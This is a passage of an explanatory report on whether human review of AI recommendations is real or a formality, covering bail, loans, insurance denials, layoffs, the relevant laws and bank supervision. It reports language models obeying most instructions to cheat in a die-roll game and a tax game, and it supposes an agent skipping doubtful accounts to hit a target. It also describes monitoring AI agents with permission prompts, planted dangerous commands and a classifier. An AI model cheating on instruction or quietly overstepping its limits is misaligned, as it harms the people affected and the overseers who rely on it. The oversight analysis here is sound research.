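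Other explanations are possible. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, but Albright excluded those offences. Judges may also have been doing what they thought the legislature wanted, which is harder to rule out. A judge who took the law as a statement of how much risk the state would accept might become more lenient without fearing blame. Albright's test can separate the recommendation's effect from that of new predictions, but it can't show whether judges followed the recommendation because it protected them from blame or because they felt a duty to. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged a few overrides, just as having to type in a price discouraged the hotel managers.

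In Albright's 2024 draft, the increase in lenient bail was 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap arose mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that these judges expected it to give them less protection from political blame. However, the link between seeing more Black defendants and responding less is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about those counties may explain it.

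Managers are less able than the judges to pass on blame. An elected judge could point to a public law, while a loan officer can only point to software that her employer bought, and her boss may reply that it was her job to check it. But her boss can also see every override and decides her pay, so she may have more to fear than a judge from rejecting advice. Even with the law to point to, the judges still required money or detained the defendant in roughly half of the cases where it recommended lenient bail.

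People can also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which give judges a recommended range. When officials miscalculated the range, the error affected the sentence. A manager who follows a recommendation to avoid blame has little reason to check it for errors.

### When the person takes the blame for the machine

Following the system does not always protect the person who follows it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it. The bank employees Lee and colleagues interviewed were in a mild form of this position, because customers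 held them responsible for the software's refusals.

Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the crash of Air France flight 447. Such cases can show that people sometimes take blame unfairly, but not how often. It can also be hard to say how much control someone had. A loan officer who had half an hour to study an application but signed it unread deserves some of the blame, even if the recommendation was wrong.

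The Kentucky judges seem to have been in nearly the opposite position. They kept their authority, while some of the blame for lenient decisions shifted to the people who wrote the recommendation. One likely reason for the difference is that voters knew the legislature had passed the law, whereas a bank's customer usually meets only the employee and doesn't know who chose the cut-off. A manager may be in both positions at once if her superiors excuse a decision because the system recommended it but the customer blames her for it.

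### Goals, rules and deniability

Managers also instruct AI systems, and some ways of instructing them make it easier to deny responsibility later. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people could cheat for money. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

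| Who or what reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

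A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were very similar.

To cheat with a rule, participants have to write something like "when the die shows one, report six", which is hard to see as anything but an instruction to lie. If they instead turn a dial towards profit, they leave the program to work out how to earn more, and can tell themselves or others that they never asked it to lie.

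Deniability can't explain all the results. Honesty fell by about 20 points when people wrote rules. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this, because people who write rules can deny little about what they intended. The figure for goals may also be exaggerated, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who chose at random would usually be counted as cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

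These participants had no boss and risked no punishment, so they were probably protecting their view of themselves or the impression they made on the researchers. A manager has more reason to want deniability, since she could lose her job. She may also be more careful, because instructions to software often leave a record.

If a bank director tells an AI agent to raise approvals by 20%, the agent might overlook doubtful accounts to reach that target without being told to. Köbis and colleagues give a real example in which a company marketed a rental-pricing algorithm as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and the algorithm fixed prices unlawfully.

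When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating by their own account, much the same as with rules. In the die-roll game, they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than people. But language models were much more likely than people to obey. Across the die-roll game and a second game about paying tax, human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, a company that replaces staff with an AI agent shouldn't assume that the agent will object to a bad order as some employees would.

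Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit in a game where group members must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegating to a machine therefore depends on the task, and in the die-roll game lying is the only way to earn more.

### Changing what managers answer for

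Many organisations could start by asking managers for reasons both when they follow the system and when they override it. If a manager must give reasons only when she overrides it, each override takes her extra time and creates a document that someone can use against her. The bank could have the officer write down her own estimate before she sees the system's, then her decision and the main reason for it. If the bakery later defaulted, the record would show that she had considered the advice and what information she had that the system lacked.

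The weakness is that people will write whatever gets them through the form. "Flight risk" was enough in Kentucky, and a loan officer could similarly write "agreed with system". A bank could limit the burden by asking for full reasons only in a random sample of cases and having a colleague read them. It's unclear whether this would improve decisions, and it wouldn't remove the regret some people feel after rejecting good advice.

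Superiors can address the fear more directly by judging how a decision was made as well as how it turned out. A loan with a 15% risk of default is a good one for this bank, but about 15 in every 100 such loans will fail. An officer who has to answer for each failure as if it were a mistake will soon stop approving these loans, even though the bank can expect to earn 375 from every 100 of them. Her superiors should instead ask whether she gathered the right information and whether her estimate was reasonable at the time.

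They still need to look at outcomes, because someone with consistently bad judgement can still explain each decision carefully. They should look at many outcomes together. If the officer estimates a 15% chance of default on each of 100 separate loans, anything from about 8 to 22 defaults would be consistent with her estimates. Thirty would suggest she is too optimistic, whereas a default on any single loan shows almost nothing. The bank should also review a sample of refusals, or it will keep rewarding mistaken refusals that nobody sees. It can't judge an executive's few large decisions in this way.

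System design can also help. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain conditions, a system should give a recommendation less often if people are too afraid to reject it. A bank whose officers never dare to overturn refusals might have the system recommend refusal only in clearer cases. Withholding uncertain outputs, known as selective abstention, would also spare officers the fear of going against advice. But the bank would lose some of the system's information, so withholding it is worthwhile only where that information is weak or the fear is strong.

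An organisation can also deliberately use recommendations to shield decision-makers from blame, as Kentucky's legislature did with judges. Before the law, judges had granted lenient bail in 32% of cases, but the law recommended it in about 90%. A bank that wants its loan officers to take more risk could have its system recommend more approvals and promise not to blame them for the resulting defaults. This would encourage approvals just as effectively if the system's approval cut-off were reckless, so the bank would have to name the person accountable for the cut-off.

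Of the safeguards for AI agents that Köbis and colleagues tested, the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, attached to the user's instruction. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective. This suggests that a company could require managers to write down what an agent must not do alongside the target it should reach. If the director who wants 20% more approvals then leaves out any limit on doubtful accounts, she will find it harder to claim that she never thought about them.

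## When is a manager's approval more than a formality?

A loan officer can write a sensible reason for approving a loan without having opened the file. A bank that requires her signature therefore knows only that she signed. Her approval is a real decision if she would have refused a bad recommendation, and for that she needs:

- time to examine the case
- information about it that does not come from the AI system
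- the competence to judge it
- the power to refuse
- no penalty for refusing.

The manager needs all five conditions at once. An expert with enough time and a complete file can't stop a loan if the software gives her no way to reject it. Authority to refuse a loan isn't enough for a trainee either, because she won't know when to use it.

### Two minutes each

Suppose a manager has to approve 200 recommendations in a day and has 400 minutes after meetings and breaks. She can spend two minutes on each. The Chinese lender's officers spend about 30 minutes with each applicant, and at that pace 200 cases in a day would take 15 people.

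If a proper review takes ten minutes, a manager with 200 recommendations to approve in a day can review 40 of them. Suppose ten of the 200 are wrong. If she picks her 40 at random, she will find two of the ten on average and approve the other eight unreviewed. She could instead spend half the day glancing at every case for a minute, and the other half properly reviewing the 20 that look most doubtful. This works better only if those 20 include at least three of the wrong ones, which depends on how many mistakes she can spot at a glance.

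ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported much faster approvals at the American health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests that the company accepted for that diagnosis, and company doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with about 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

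Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes and is not AI, that it covers common and fairly cheap tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. (Patients may still have to pay the bill.)

The doctors can't have read most of the files in an average of 1.2 seconds, but their denials weren't necessarily wrong. If a doctor had carefully established that a test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, she could reasonably apply that conclusion to 1,000 claims at once. The real decision would then be to adopt the rule, so Cigna would have to identify who made that decision and explain how a patient with unusual circumstances could have a claim considered individually.

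Patients have sued Cigna over the practice. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

### Choices made before approval

A manager with plenty of time may still have little left to decide. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, a company executive, describes a recruiter, a credit officer and a procurement director who each approve a final choice after an AI system has determined what they see.

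Filtering narrows a manager's choice most drastically. If 200 people apply for a job and the system shows the recruiter ten, it has rejected 190 without her. The choice left to her can be measured in bits, the unit of entropy. Picking one of 200 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and picking one of ten takes 3.3. By this measure, filtering accounts for 57% of the selection.

Ranking keeps every option available but influences which ones the manager studies. If she has two minutes to choose a supplier, she may never get to the sixth on the list. Defaults determine what happens to the cases she doesn't reach. On a busy day, the bank will issue more refusals if they go out at five o'clock unless she objects, but its decisions will be delayed if nothing goes out until she approves it.

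Summaries can leave a manager without independent information. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a manager with her own sources catches 80% of those errors, so 1% of decisions are wrong. Now suppose she sees only the system's summary, and half of the errors arise because the system misread a fact, such as a bakery's turnover. She reads the same wrong turnover and has no reason to doubt it. Even if she still catches 80% of the other errors, 3% of decisions will be wrong.

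People with independent information don't always use it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, describes a flight-simulator experiment that Skitka and others published in 1999. Participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to warn them about, while participants without the aid missed only 3%.

Bader also worries about competence, asking who will be able to judge difficult cases in five years if junior employees no longer do the work that teaches them how. He offers no data on how quickly such skills fade, but a company that uses experienced staff to check its AI needs some way to replace them.

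He also suggests that companies record what a system ranked, filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the outcome. A company could also test the filter, for example by adding a few randomly selected rejected applicants to each shortlist without labelling them. If recruiters chose them about as often as the other applicants, the filter would be removing people the recruiters wanted to see.

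### Staff held to a prediction

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's algorithm concerns the power to reject its recommendations and the penalty for doing so. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer, built the algorithm, which is called nH Predict. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, it compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care she should need.

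Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His UnitedHealth plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements.

Their case draws on reporting about staff targets. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

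For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average across all her patients, she could give one patient two extra days only by cutting a total of about two days from other patients' stays. Either way, an employee who thought a patient needed longer would have been free to say so, but with a personal reason not to.

UnitedHealth disputes the plaintiffs' account. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, told Becker's that the lawsuit has no merit and that the company does not use the tool to decide coverage. Optum describes the tool as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says coverage decisions follow federal Medicare criteria and the terms of the plan.

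The reported target and Optum's reply could both be accurate. Staff who don't decide coverage might have tried to keep the stay to its predicted length, and a doctor might then have signed a denial based on their file. The doctor's signature would be more than a formality if the doctor had examined the patient's needs independently.

No court has decided this. The claims that survive are about contracts, because the company's documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for a later stage. It did order UnitedHealth to hand over:

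- documents on whether the company designed the model to supplant doctors' decisions
- records about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017
- documents about how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the model.

The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the model's source code or data. The evidence it ordered is more useful for finding out whether staff could disagree with the model than for measuring the model's accuracy.

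The widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so 90% is not the error rate for all denials. But the 9,980 patients who didn't appeal may have been too ill or too discouraged, so the lack of appeals isn't evidence that their denials were right.

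The court's order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase makes it more likely that the change affected decisions, although stricter policies introduced at the same time could also have raised the rate.

The case isn't expected to be ready for trial until around 6 December 2027, and the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat it as a class action (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about premiums. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because their premiums covered a claims review they didn't get. If the court accepts that theory, it will have to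 decide how much more a real human review is worth than a nominal one.

### Layoffs without a reviewer

Some managers say they don't review AI decisions even when someone's job depends on them. In July 2026, ResumeTemplates.com, which offers CV templates, commissioned a survey of 1,000 managers at US companies with more than 500 employees. The resulting report, *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), found that 59% used AI to help decide whom to lay off, 43% at least occasionally let AI make such a decision without human review, and 17% did so often or all the time.

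The sponsor and the trade publication HR Dive both present the 43% as a share of all the managers. If it were a share of only the 59% who used AI for layoffs, it would equal about 25% of all the managers.

In the same survey, 91% of managers said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but managers can't disagree with a decision they haven't reviewed. Of those who were very confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it decide unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those who had no confidence in it. Many managers also lacked the knowledge to judge the tool, since 38% had received no training in using AI ethically for personnel decisions and 58% could not confirm that their company had tested it for bias.

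Everyone in the survey already used AI to make decisions about their staff, so these figures don't describe American managers in general. The polling company, Pollfish, recruited people online who met income and education requirements. The answers are self-reported, and "letting AI make a layoff decision" could mean anything from firing people automatically to sending an unread list to a personnel department that then checked it. The sponsor also benefits from publicity about job losses.

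A similar survey by ResumeBuilder.com in 2025 found that 20% of 1,342 managers often or always let AI make personnel decisions without human input. The law firm Proskauer prefaced that result with "If a recent survey is to be believed" in *Survey of managers highlights the widespread use and potential risks*. The two surveys share most of their weaknesses, so their agreement adds little. They are evidence that some managers skip the review, but they don't reliably measure how many do.

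### What the law counts as human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Even when a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

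The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidance. A token review doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to rely on a human decision that is only nominal, because it treats a decisive credit score as a decision in itself. The court did not set a percentage of cases in which a lender must agree with the score before the score counts as a decision. It also did not rule on a bank whose own officers read each file carefully and usually agree with an accurate system.

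The EU AI Act regulates the reviewer's position more directly. It applies strict duties to "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to hire, promote or dismiss people or to assess individuals' creditworthiness. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

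Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A bank that asked a trainee to sign refusals she was not allowed to change would break this rule. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

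From January 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, including lending and employment decisions, to give notice and explain how the technology works. These duties apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

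| What the reviewer needs | GDPR guidance | EU AI Act | California privacy rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but "necessary support" | No minimum |
| Independent information | All relevant data | Not explicit | Other relevant information |
| Competence | Yes | Yes, with training | Must be able to interpret the output |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty for refusing | Not explicit | Not explicit | Not explicit |

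A bank could therefore give an officer training, a full file and written authority to refuse, but also assign her 200 cases a day and pay her a bonus for agreeing with the system. She would meet most of the explicit tests in the table, but a regulator might reasonably conclude that her involvement was still a token gesture.

If a manager signs an AI system's list of dismissals without reading it, a worker could argue that the AI alone had fired her, in breach of California's September 2026 ban on AI-only firing. The employer would point to the manager's signature. How much the ban protects workers depends on what counts as a human decision.

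California's rules for health insurance are more specific about what the reviewer must do. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified clinician can deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must first consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which is hard to do when approving denials in batches.

Workplace routines can also weaken legal authority. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, observes that management's rules take effect only as far as staff adopt them in daily routines. If everyone in a department approves recommendations within two minutes, an officer who takes 20 will stand out, even if her job description allows it.

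### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. The policies depend on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research suggested that people often can't do this reliably. When they can't, Green argues, the requirement makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and shifts responsibility from the agency that chose it to the employee who operates it.

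Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require the agency to justify using one for that decision, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit its case to public review.

Oversight sometimes works, as it did in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial. That result contradicts any claim that people can't add anything useful to an algorithm, although Green could answer that it took a randomised trial to find this out.

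Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in an automated process can do more than correct errors. They can also explain a decision to the person it affects, treat her with respect, or slow a process that would otherwise go too fast. A banker who can't change a refusal may still help the applicant understand it. However, a law has to specify which of these jobs the person is there to do, because someone who is good at explaining decisions may be bad at catching mistakes.

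Green's demand for evidence would also be hard to meet, since few companies could run a trial before every use of AI. Faced with a strict burden of proof, some would remove the reviewer and defend a fully automated system instead. The demand is most reasonable where a company cites its reviewers as the main reason a risky system is safe.

### Careful reviewers and idle ones

The evidence that companies usually have is an override rate. If the system is wrong in a share p of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, and she wrongly reverses a share f of its sound recommendations, then

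override rate = pc + (1 − p)f

Very different situations can produce the same rate:

| | System's errors (p) | Errors caught (c) | Sound advice reversed (f) | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good system, careful reviewer | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Poor system, idle reviewer | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Perfect system, erratic reviewer | 0% | – | 2% | 2% | 2% |

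A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect a poor system or a stubborn manager. Changes in the rate are more informative but still need explaining. If overrides fall by half in a month when neither the system nor the kind of cases it handles has changed, the reviewers may have stopped reading the recommendations.

Such figures are hard to interpret, and the programming agent Claude Code is an example. By default, it asks the user's permission before it edits a file or runs a command, although Anthropic, the AI company that makes it, began replacing that default in August 2026. The users are mostly programmers, but they face the same problem as a manager with a long queue of approvals.

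People give an AI agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data from February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

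Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, and it is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo. The rise could also reflect a growing tolerance for risk. Anthropic's account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), acknowledges that some of it may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the agent more than average from the start.

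*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments fell by 22%. These changes could mean that reviewers grew careless or that the agents started to write better code.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so 97% could be about right. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, so approving it did no damage.

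Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier (software that checks each command) blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

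Anthropic published these results to justify giving the classifier a larger role in its product, and the conditions were unfavourable to the testers. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not what for. The comparison also omits how often each side blocked harmless commands. The 13.6% is therefore not a good estimate for a manager who approves payments from her own budget. The decline over a session is more likely to apply elsewhere, because the testers had little at stake throughout.

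A bank could run a similar test on its loan officers. Suppose an officer handles 200 recommendations a day, and the bank gives her two planted errors a day for 25 working days. If she catches 45 of the 50, she is clearly reading the files, and if she catches five, she probably isn't. If she catches 20, her true detection rate is probably between about 27% and 54%, which is precise enough to distinguish her from an officer who catches 45 or one who catches five.

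The result also makes her override rate more useful. If the bank includes some cases where it knows the recommendation is sound, it can measure f as well as c, and then rearrange the formula to estimate how often the system is wrong:

p = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

If a manager overrides 2% of recommendations, catches 40% of planted errors and never reverses sound advice, the system is wrong in about 5% of cases, and she misses the errors in 3%. This assumes that she catches real errors as often as planted ones, so the bank should plant copies of mistakes the system has made before instead of inventing obvious ones.

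Reviewers might do better if they made fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A manager might spend her 400 minutes reviewing the rule for a batch of loans and a sample of the cases. But Anthropic planted its errors only in the individual requests, so the higher rejection rate for plans could mean that people read plans more closely or that they have stronger opinions about how to do the job.

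## How does risk tolerance decide which AI uses go ahead?

A bank has to decide whether to use an AI system for a job before it decides how closely people should check the system's advice. It might let software sort customers' emails unsupervised, let it recommend small loans that an officer approves, and not use it for mergers. The board's risk appetite gives a general direction, but staff can't apply it until somebody has turned it into numbers, such as how sure the bank must be before it acts and how many errors it will accept.

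### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that acting on a recommendation gains G if the recommendation is right and loses L if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If it is right with probability p, the expected result is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 90, the organisation should act only if the recommendation is more than 90% likely to be right. The same formula gives the 20% cut-off for the bakery's loan. The bank would gain 15 if the loan is repaid and lose 60 if it isn't, so it has to be at least 80% sure of repayment, which leaves at most a 20% chance of default.

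An organisation that particularly dislikes losses can count them at more than their face value. If it weighs them double, L becomes 180 and the threshold rises to 180/190, or 94.7%. For the bakery's loan, the highest acceptable risk of default falls from 20% to about 11%. A loan officer who put the risk at 15% would now have to refuse, although nothing about the bakery has changed. (Fear of personal blame can push her own threshold higher still.)

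Most organisations can also pay someone to check the recommendation first. Suppose a check costs 2 and always finds the right answer. Checking is then worth 10p − 2, while acting automatically is worth 10p − 90(1 − p). Checking is better than acting automatically when p is below 97.8%, and better than doing nothing when p is above 20%. A less tolerant organisation or a less reliable reviewer changes these limits:

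| | Do nothing | Send to a reviewer | Act automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reviewer | Below 20% | 20% to 97.8% | Above 97.8% |
| Perfect reviewer, losses count double | Below 20% | 20% to 98.9% | Above 98.9% |
| Reviewer who catches 60% of errors | Below 82.6% | 82.6% to 96.3% | Above 96.3% |

The organisation that counts losses double sends more cases to people. When the reviewer is weak, many doubtful recommendations are no longer worth considering because too many errors would get through, and some fairly safe ones go ahead unchecked because the check would add too little to be worthwhile.

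The formula assumes that the organisation knows p. If a system reports 95% confidence in decisions that it gets right only 88% of the time, the organisation expects to gain 5 per decision but loses 2. A language model whose output includes "95% sure" may be no more accurate than one that gives no confidence figure, so somebody has to compare the model's confidence figures with its record before using them in the formula.

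### A limit on errors

Even if each decision passes its threshold, the total damage can be more than the organisation will accept. A manager might therefore also set a monthly limit on uncorrected errors, such as 20. If a system makes 2,000 decisions a month and gets 3% wrong, it makes 60 errors. If reviewers catch and correct 60% of those errors, or 36, then 24 remain, which is over the limit.

The manager could bring the average down to 20 in several ways:

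- improve the system until it gets only 2.5% of decisions wrong
- improve the review until it catches 67% of errors
- cut the number of decisions to about 1,670.

She could also easily raise the limit to 25, so a limit restrains her only if someone else has to approve changes to it.

An average of 20 errors a month would not reliably meet the limit, because the number of errors varies by chance. If errors occur independently, the total will exceed 20 in about 44% of months. The average has to be about 14 to stay within the limit 95% of the time. The process that averages 24 will still meet the limit in about one month out of four, so a single good month is little evidence that the problem has gone away.

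Counting errors also gives each one the same weight, although 20 small loans on slightly wrong terms may cost less than one large payment to a fraudster. An organisation can add a limit on the money lost. Undiscovered errors are harder to handle, because a manager who is close to her limit has little reason to look for them.

### What NIST and bank supervisors ask for

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which advises organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, check that a system's remaining risk does not exceed it, and explicitly decide whether to proceed. NIST expects senior executives to take responsibility for these decisions. It does not prescribe a tolerance, because acceptable risk depends on what the system is for. A company could therefore complete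 the documentation step with a limit of either 20 or 500 errors a month.

Banks have had more detailed advice, and American supervisors replaced most of it in 2026. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losing money by relying on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that many descriptions of bank rules still cite. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

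The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends the closest oversight for the models that matter most, based on their purpose and how much business they affect. A bank sets its own performance thresholds and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model whose errors persistently exceed them. People with enough expertise, independence and influence to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. Banks normally test a model before first using it, but the guidance lets them use it sooner to meet an urgent business need, in which case they should consider restricting it or watching it more closely.

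The FDIC's version of the older guidance (2024) listed oversight by the board and senior management among the controls. The 2026 text sets no such expectation for boards and does not require a risk appetite to be set. It is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

The April guidance covers the model that scores the bakery's application but not a language model that drafts the case for lending, because the agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The OCC addressed those systems on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework covers what regulators used to call artificial intelligence, including systems that are no cleverer than people.

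| | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued by | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | OCC |
| Main subject | Statistical models, and AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Generative and agentic AI |
| Written for | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Examiners |
| Creates binding requirements | No | No |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. Examiners may still ask who sets the bank's risk appetite and who reports problems to the board. They look at what would happen if a system failed, whether the bank could reverse the damage, and how much the system can do alone. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts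 internal documents. The law firm Jones Day describes four illustrative tiers in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), ranging from Tier 4, for tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for largely autonomous systems that could affect customers or money.

The OCC also considers how much time reviewers have, for which the European and Californian rules set no minimum. Greenberg Traurig notes that examiners may doubt oversight that consists of high-volume approvals or leaves people too little time to step in.

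Some controls the OCC mentions build risk tolerance into software. A rate limit caps how often an agent can act. If a bank limits an agent to 50 payments an hour of up to $200 each, the agent can't pay out more than $10,000 in an hour, whatever its confidence level.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Federal supervisors were asking similar questions before the OCC's framework appeared. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the supervisors had asked banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they could shut the agents down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

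A bank that follows all this advice still has to choose the limit. Two banks with the same model and customers could reasonably choose different limits, so it matters why some organisations accept more risk than others.

### Do bolder companies adopt more AI?

Because researchers can't observe a chief executive's risk tolerance directly, Bai and Ringov, in *Human Values Meet Artificial Intelligence*, use political ideology as a stand-in, on the theory that conservatives care more about stability. They scored chief executives from −2 (extremely liberal) to 2 (extremely conservative) based on their political donations, and measured AI adoption by the number of job adverts a company posted for skills such as machine learning. Their sample was 6,702 annual observations of large and medium-sized US listed companies between 2010 and 2018, all of which they had classed as politically neutral at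 the start.

The raw correlation between chief executives' conservatism and AI hiring is −0.02, which is practically zero. A clear effect appears only when Bai and Ringov control for other differences and use *instrumental variables*. This method uses only the part of a chief executive's ideology that outside factors predict, here the past politics of the company's top managers, its home state and the federal government. In that analysis, each additional point of conservatism lowers the logarithm of the number of AI job adverts by 0.453.

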